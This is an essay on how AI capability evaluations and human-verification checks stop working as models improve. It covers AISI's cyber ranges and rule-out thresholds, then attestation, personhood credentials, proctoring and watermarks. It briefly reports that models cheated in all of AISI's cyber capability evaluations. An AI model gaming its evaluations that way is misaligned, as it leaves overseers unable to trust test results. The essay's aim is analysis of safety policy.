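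One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded twice as often and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

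AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. Building it took five months, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did.

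AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run was lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

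AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. Even so, nobody can now base a safety case for these two models on the claim that they cannot break into a hardened network, and their safety depends on the safeguards that AISI switched off.

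OpenAI had reached a similar point before releasing the first of them. Its policy reserves the rating "Critical" for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI announced that the coming model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" that level. It then increased its testing of safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had reached Critical.

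### From fallen tests to expiring safeguards

The record of human-only tests suggests an argument about all such safeguards:

1. Machines have passed many human-only tests, and recently they have done so within months.
2. Capability-gated safeguards depend on the same kind of gap, a task that machines cannot yet do.
3. So these safeguards should be expected to expire soon.

The first premise is well supported for prominent tests that developers are trying to pass. At the rate since 2024, a new test has very roughly an even chance of lasting a year. ARC-AGI-3 and the second version of Anthropic's take-home exam each lasted about half a year, and Zero Energy lasted even less time. AISI began its harder ranges after the April result and needed five months to build the range, so it was probably ready no earlier than September. However, it has no published human baseline, so it cannot be counted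 as defeated.

Models have not yet beaten every test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite.

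The second premise is only partly true. It fits CAPTCHAs fully, but developers have different incentives with rule-out evaluations. A developer wins attention when its model solves a famous puzzle, but faces extra costs and scrutiny when its model passes a test for dangerous skills. Developers therefore have less reason to train models for such tests, and some reason not to search thoroughly for those skills.

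Human scores define success on ARC-AGI-3, but they do not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on part of a set of questions about unusual biology, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the set. Anthropic treats this as a weak signal because it does not know what score would show that a model could help someone build a weapon.

The conclusion holds only in a narrower form, which is that a particular test soon stops being useful for clearing new models. A finding about an existing model lasts longer because the model doesn't change, though better harnesses can overturn that too. Using several tests also helps a developer less than it might expect. If each of three tests had an independent 49% chance of lasting a year, at least one would survive 87% of the time. But general progress can defeat many tests at once, as happened to most of Anthropic's autonomy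 tests with Opus 4.6, so the true chance is lower.

### Whether the cases were picked because they fell

A list of famous tests is biased towards those that models eventually passed. The rule-out evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* are a better sample because the company chose them for their connection to a danger, also ran them on earlier models, and published the failures along with the successes.

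The table of autonomy results covers eight tests if the two versions of the forecasting problem count as one. Opus 4.6 passed five outright, passed the easier part of two others (the forecasting problem and the compiler), and narrowly missed the threshold on the software problems. That is a high success rate, and the list was not compiled to show one. However, all eight results come from a single model and a single company, and most of the tests involve programming, the skill developers have worked on hardest. In programming and machine learning, the results therefore counter the objection that the examples were selected to fit the pattern, but that objection remains open for less related skills.

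### Dangerous skills that nobody trains for

Models improve fastest at what developers train them to do. If developers leave a dangerous skill out of training, a safeguard that relies on the model lacking that skill might last much longer than a public benchmark.

The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Removing the material took away about a sixth of the unfiltered model's 57.5-point gain over that predecessor.

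The filter may have missed some relevant text, so general ability may not account for all of the remaining 48 points. But most of the skill evidently came from something Moonshot did not remove, and programming is the obvious candidate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the same pattern in other models, with hacking ability emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy, without explicit training.

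A drop to 81% gives little protection. The filter doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 in 100, but an attacker can try again. If two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with the data and enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

The objection is stronger for biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialized data and practical experience. AISI studied data filtering in openly available protein models and found it effective and selective, although further training could undo it. Trials with people also suggest slower progress than automated tests do. In one, experts' protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus averaged 8.4 critical errors with Claude Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The groups had different amounts of time, which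 may explain the increase with Opus 4.6, but neither change is close to the jump on Zero Energy.

In that trial Anthropic had originally treated fewer than 4.5 critical errors as an important sign of danger. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, because it thought a protocol would need fewer errors than that to work in practice. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both figures, so the change did not affect its release. But a developer that can relax a threshold as scores approach it can keep relying on a rule-out test indefinitely, even if each change has a good reason.

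### A test can fall long before the danger arrives

Rule-out evaluations are meant to be easier than causing the harm they guard against, so that a model passes them first. A pass is then an early warning. For example, Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for automating research, and METR still agreed months later that the risk was very low. Passes can also overstate ability when models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

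This objection is right that an expired safeguard does not mean catastrophe is imminent. But the safeguard has still failed, because a developer whose model has passed the test no longer knows how close the model is to being dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart add that the time between the warning and the danger could be short or even zero. One improvement may produce both the tested skill and the dangerous one, and a better harness can raise both at once.

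In cybersecurity, the early tests gave only about ten months' notice. Anthropic's cyber tests were saturated in February 2026, a model first broke into AISI's small network in April, and AISI reported in December that a model had compromised its hardened network. That was enough time to strengthen the protections around a model, but companies with old software may need longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience now.

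### What a policy should state in advance

A developer can plan for the end of a rule-out test without knowing exactly when the danger will arrive. Its policy should state the date after which a model's failure on the test stops counting as evidence, the score at which work on a successor begins, and what will replace the test.

A developer can set the expiry date from a capability trend, as long as it uses the faster of the plausible rates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. Suppose a test requires tasks four times as long as the best model can manage, which is two doublings away. The test would last 16 months at the November rate and 9.4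 months at the February rate. If a replacement takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, work on it would have to start within about four and a half months at the February rate.

A new model or a markedly better harness should bring the date forward. The spread of similar abilities to models that anyone can download should do the same, since users can remove those models' safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

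Regular reporting does not remove the need for a date. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may cover events only up to 30 days before publication. Its information could be seven months old just before the next one appears. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models could complete tasks nearly three times as long by then. The documents released with each new model fill part of that gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarks that the month between the coverage date and the August 2026 report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now feels long.

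A warning score has to leave room for the next model's improvement. One simple rule is to subtract the largest recent jump between successive models from the threshold. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% at the first attempt, Opus 4.5 solved 79% and Opus 4.6 solved 93%. With a threshold of 90%, the 19-point jump to Opus 4.5 would put the warning score at 71%. Opus 4.5 would then have triggered the warning before Opus 4.6 passed the threshold.

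A warning score works only for tests with intermediate scores. OpenAI's models went from never fully solving Zero Energy to solving it every time, so a warning based on the success rate would have come too late. Counting completed steps is more informative. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged half of the 32 steps about two months before Mythos Preview completed them all. The policy also has to specify the harness and the computing budget, or a developer could stay below the warning score by testing with a weaker setup.

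The replacement may be a harder test, a protection that works even if the model has the skill, or a limit on who can use the model. Without a replacement, a developer has to improvise once a model passes the test, as Anthropic did with its survey. But Anthropic had already promised, when it released Opus 4.5, that every more capable model would get a sabotage risk report written to the standard that AI R&D-4 requires. It therefore wrote one for Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model had not crossed that threshold.

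Anthropic objects to specifying tests years ahead because the best tests change too quickly. That is a good reason not to fix the next test in advance, but it does not apply to an expiry date, which only commits the developer to stop relying on the old test. If no replacement is ready by that date, the cautious default is to protect the model as if it had passed. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it applied the stronger protections without establishing that the model needed them.

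## Checks that do not rest on a capability gap

When machines are about to pass a test, its owner can write a harder one or check something other than ability. A website can check that the visitor is using an approved phone, or is a person who doesn't have an account yet. An editor can check where a picture or an essay came from. These checks depend on whether someone trustworthy vouches for the visitor or the file, and on how much a cheat would have to pay for the same backing.

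### Devices that vouch for their software

In device attestation, hardware in a visitor's phone or computer certifies the software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a protected chip.
2. When a website asks for proof, privileged code on the device checks which software is running, and the chip signs the result.
3. The manufacturer or a partner checks the signature and confirms to the website that the device is genuine and its software approved.

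Mozilla (2026), which makes Firefox, describes two systems that vouch for a visitor's device. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would have vouched for the browser and operating system as well. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, show only that some approved device received the token. Each Apple device gets a limited, renewable batch of these single-use tokens. According to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, the web-security company Cloudflare already lets Safari users with these tokens skip CAPTCHAs.

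The issuer must not be able to recognize its own tokens later, or it could track people across the web. A blind signature is one way to prevent this, and it works even with tiny numbers. Suppose a signature s is valid for token t if s³ leaves a remainder of t when divided by 33. Only the issuer knows the secret exponent, 7, that produces valid signatures.

1. The user picks the token 5 and a random mask, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40. Divided by 33, this leaves 7, which the user sends.
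2. The issuer calculates 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back.
3. The user divides by the mask and gets 14.
4. A website checks the signature: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and another token with a different mask would have produced the same 7. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

Attestation relies on the manufacturer's control of the device and on the price of devices. It does not show that a person is holding the device, so an attacker can run agents on many approved phones. A $100 phone that gets ten tokens a day for a year costs 2.7 cents per token, little more than the cent or two that a paid CAPTCHA solver charges. If each phone could open only one account, the cost would be $100 per account. The protection therefore depends on the limit per device at least as much as on the attestation.

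It also shuts people out, including Linux users and owners of older or custom-built machines, according to United Nations University. Mozilla objects that a few manufacturers would decide which software people may use on the web. Mozilla has a stake in this because it competes with Apple's and Google's browsers, but the objection is sound, because under Google's plan a site could have refused every browser that wasn't on its list.

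### Websites that vouch for their users

Cloudflare announced a different approach on 22 June 2026. It is developing a protocol called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify, and plans to submit it for standardization. Websites, not manufacturers, would do the vouching. Mozilla's technical description has four steps:

1. A site that knows a user through something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, gives the user's browser a batch of anonymous tokens. Mozilla calls this site an Anchor.
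2. When the user visits another site, the browser trades a token for a credential. The party that issues the credential, called the Moderator, is usually the visited site itself. It can check that the token came from an Anchor it trusts, but not which one.
3. The credential holds a balance that the site cannot read. On each visit the browser proves that the balance is high enough, and the Moderator raises or lowers it according to the visitor's behaviour.
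4. To shut a visitor out, the Moderator declines to return an updated credential.

The site therefore learns little more than whether the visitor is within its limit. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft standard for this type of credential, requires a visitor to get the credential back from one use before starting the next, so two people cannot use copies at once. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies another type, which works a fixed number of times and leaves no link between the uses.

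Mozilla's design for PACT does not prove that a human is in the loop, although Cloudflare presents it that way. One of Mozilla's examples of an Anchor is a VPN provider, and somebody with three VPN subscriptions could presumably get three allowances. PACT limits volume, and Mozilla argues that sites need nothing more, because bots do harm by operating beyond human scale. That argument is convincing for comment spam but less so for an opinion poll, which a few dozen agents could tip by Westwood's calculations.

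Attackers will look for the cheapest Anchor. Suppose a token costs them $50 from one Anchor and 5 cents from another. The Moderator cannot tell the two tokens apart, so it has to give both visitors the same starting allowance. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show Moderators which Anchors the abuse comes from, so they could drop the weak ones. But if every Moderator keeps only a few large Anchors, those become the new gatekeepers, a danger Mozilla acknowledges. Visitors without any tokens would fall back on a login or a CAPTCHA, so part of the system would still rest on a capability gap.

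PACT has no measured results yet. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported at the end of July that the protocol was not in operation, and Mozilla wrote that the whole design still needed a rigorous security analysis.

### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a stricter limit. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has no other credential from the same issuer, and reveals nothing else:

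1. A person gives the issuer, perhaps a government office, evidence that is hard to produce without being someone in particular, such as a passport or an appearance in person.
2. The issuer checks that it has not enrolled this person before and puts a credential on the person's phone.
3. When a service asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the service that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
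4. The phone also derives a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the name of the service. The pseudonym is always the same at that service, which can therefore refuse a second account or enforce a ban. Pseudonyms at different services have no visible connection.
5. The credential expires after a while and the holder has to renew it, which makes a stolen or purchased one less useful.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that none becomes too powerful. Each person gets only one credential from each issuer, so with five issuers, a person could open five accounts at a service that accepts them all. An attacker who wanted 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 2,000 people. By contrast, one paid worker who takes ten seconds per CAPTCHA and gets 85% right can solve enough for 10,000 accounts in about 33 hours.

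The paper bases these credentials on AI's inability to pass for a person offline or to break modern cryptography. The credentials therefore still depend on limits to what machines can do, but these limits differ in kind from those behind a picture puzzle. People cannot break good cryptography either, and getting better at reading images does not enable a machine to appear at a counter in person.

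Both limits need watching. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the US National Security Agency warned in December of discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. British officials confirmed one such discovery and saw no immediate threat, but they did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it affects anonymous credentials. If it did, issuers could switch to other algorithms but would have to replace the credentials already issued.

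Enrolment is the more pressing weakness. An issuer that accepts a video selfie with an identity card relies on machines being unable to fake a face, which is an ordinary capability gap. US government guidance suggests asking an applicant on a video call to move their head in specific ways, but Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly mimic such movements. In-person enrolment avoids this problem but costs much more.

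### Rented people and scanned eyes

Even perfect enrolment cannot stop people from selling or lending their credentials. Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, required its members to prove at regular intervals that each was a unique human, and gave them rewards. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found that hidden pools of accounts soon emerged, with real people behind the accounts who were not acting independently. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and at best paid the participants for proving their uniqueness. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, a summary of the same research, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022 and received about 48% of the rewards.

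Idena's result shows that a system can verify that its users are human and still let one person control several accounts. But Idena was small and paid its users, which made renting accounts unusually attractive. The result doesn't show what would happen with a government credential that people also need for their taxes.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging these services by how much an attacker must pay for each credential after the first. Ideally, the first would be free and any more would be impossible to buy.

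The best-known personhood project is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. (Several people who wrote *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not endorse any particular system.) World's Orb device photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. People who download World's app must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

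In October 2026 World made its check available to companies that use Zoom. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that the system compares the picture taken by the Orb, a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. World promotes the product by citing an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake.

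A match with a face the Orb has already recorded is better evidence than a convincing face alone. But a single check keeps the badge active on the account for 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if an employer extends it, so someone could pass the check in the morning and use a deepfake of themselves in an afternoon meeting. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes similar tools for banks, though Torpey mentions that no bank had yet been named as a customer.

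Regulators have hindered World more than forgers have. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images excessive. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of the biometric data World had gathered there, and that October the Philippines ordered World to cease. Authorities in both countries found that World had undermined people's consent by offering them cryptocurrency. A personhood system needs many members to be useful. Paying people recruits them quickly, but it may also attract those most willing to rent out their credentials.

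Other people cannot enrol at all. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification document, and they worry that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. They also expect that people who choose not to verify themselves may have their writing dismissed, which can make a voluntary credential nearly compulsory.

### Agents that act with permission

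If a person with a valid credential asks an AI agent to buy two concert tickets, the question "Is this a human?" has no useful answer, because software is clicking for a real customer. Such visits are becoming common. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) cites Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that bots make up around 56% of internet traffic, although this includes every kind of bot.

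Manic argues that websites never used to have to separate whether a visitor is a person from whether an agent is allowed. In PACT, an agent could carry its user's credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could act as an Anchor and vouch for it. Adler and colleagues similarly propose that people use their personhood credentials to back their agents. A marketplace could then tell that five supposedly separate bidders belong to one person without learning who that person is.

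Verifying people works where a site needs to hold them responsible or limit each person's share. A ticket seller, for example, can allow two tickets per person and ignore who does the clicking. Verification isn't enough where a particular person must do the task themselves, because a verified survey participant can hand the questions to an agent, and a verified student can submit a chatbot's essay. Westwood's proposal that survey platforms verify real people would therefore stop one attacker from posing as hundreds of participants, but it wouldn't stop honest-looking participants from delegating their answers.

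### Exams in a supervised room

When it matters who does the work, the organizer can watch it being done. At a supervised exam, staff check each candidate against an identity document, collect phones and other devices, hand out questions nobody has seen, and watch the room until they have collected the answers. Because the exam relies on control of a physical space, it works even if a model could answer every question, as long as candidates can't reach the model.

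Supervision fails when a candidate sends a stand-in, hides an earpiece, obtains the questions early or bribes the staff. Blocking the network doesn't help against a model that runs on the hidden device. Supervision over a webcam is much weaker, because it depends on software to detect fakes and on a camera that shows only part of the room.

Supervising a test in person costs a school little, but it can cost an employer more. One supervisor paid $30 an hour to watch 30 people for three hours costs $3 per candidate, but job applicants may live in different countries, which makes them harder to gather in one room. Travel, fixed dates and unfamiliar rooms also put some people at a disadvantage, including many with disabilities.

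A supervised exam also changes what the organizer measures. If Hume had replaced Anthropic's take-home test with a supervised exam that banned AI tools, he would have measured applicants' unaided skill, which is easier to verify but less representative of the job.

### Watermarks and signed records

The remaining checks examine a file for evidence of its origin. A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer of an AI model adds to its output. In one method for text, the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how often words from the favoured halves occur.

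In 200 words by a person, the expected number of words from the favoured half is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.1. If the model picks from the favoured half 70% of the time, the count is 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations too high. Chance would produce that less than once in 100 million texts. If someone rewrites the text so that only half of the model's choices survive, the count falls to about 120. Chance would produce a count that high in roughly 3 texts out of 1,000, so a school that checks thousands of essays could not treat such a count as proof that a model wrote the text.

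A watermark depends on developers' cooperation, not on the accidental differences between model and human writing that detectors of AI-written text rely on. Adler and colleagues point out that users of some open models can delete the watermarking step from the code. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

A signed provenance record marks authentic material. A camera calculates a short fingerprint of each picture and signs the fingerprint with a key stored in the device. Editing software can add signed entries for later changes. If anyone alters a pixel without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches. Adler and colleagues mention Truepic, a smartphone application that signs photos this way.

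The signature shows that a particular device recorded the picture, but the scene in front of the lens may itself be a screen showing an AI-generated image. Records are also easily lost, since a screenshot doesn't keep them, and most genuine pictures never had one. Writing has no equivalent of the camera. A word processor could certify that somebody typed an essay, but not that the typist composed it.

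Both methods also miss deception that involves no false content. In an example from *Personhood credentials*, many AI-run accounts repost messages that real people wrote. Every message would pass a check of its origin, but the accounts only appear to be a crowd of real people.

### Whether these checks last longer

The history is too short to estimate how long these checks last. Apple's tokens have been in use for over four years, Google gave up its version of attestation before deployment, and Idena reached its crisis after 33 months. None of these outcomes resulted from a model learning a new skill, so such checks plausibly depend less on AI progress than CAPTCHAs do. But Idena's 33 months are a reason not to assume that they generally last longer.

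Models can also weaken these checks indirectly, by making a successful cheat more valuable. Suppose a fake account earns a spammer $2 a month. If the spammer pays a worker $1.50 a month to run it, that leaves at most 50 cents to rent somebody's credential. If an AI system runs the account for 5 cents, that leaves $1.95. The credential is as hard to forge as before, but the most the spammer can offer its holder has almost quadrupled.

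| Check | Main cost of keeping it going | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA with frequent new formats | Designing puzzles, and visitors' time | Each format lasts for less time |
| Device attestation | Approved hardware for every user | Each device in an attacker's hands can do more |
| Personhood credential | Enrolling people and renewing their credentials | Rented credentials gain value, and remote enrolment becomes easier to fake |
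| Supervised exam | Staff, rooms and travel for every sitting | A smuggled device gives better answers |
| Watermark | Developers' cooperation | Unmarked models become good enough to use instead |
| Signed record | Compatible cameras and software | Staged or re-photographed scenes look more convincing |

Frequent renewal is still cheaper where little is at stake. A small forum can change its puzzles and limit how often newcomers post, without asking anyone for a passport. But renewal cannot raise an attacker's cost above what a human solver charges, whereas personhood credentials can, because there are only so many people to rent them from and a service can ban each one after its first abuse. That might justify the expense of credentials for something like the 2017 US consultation on internet regulation, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments, according to Adler and colleagues.

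None of these checks can replace a rule-out evaluation for AI developers, because knowing who is using a model doesn't reveal what the model can do. The checks can help once a model has passed such an evaluation and its developer has to restrict access. A developer that bans a customer for misuse could require a personhood credential to stop the same person from returning under a new name, although that person could still borrow someone else's credential.
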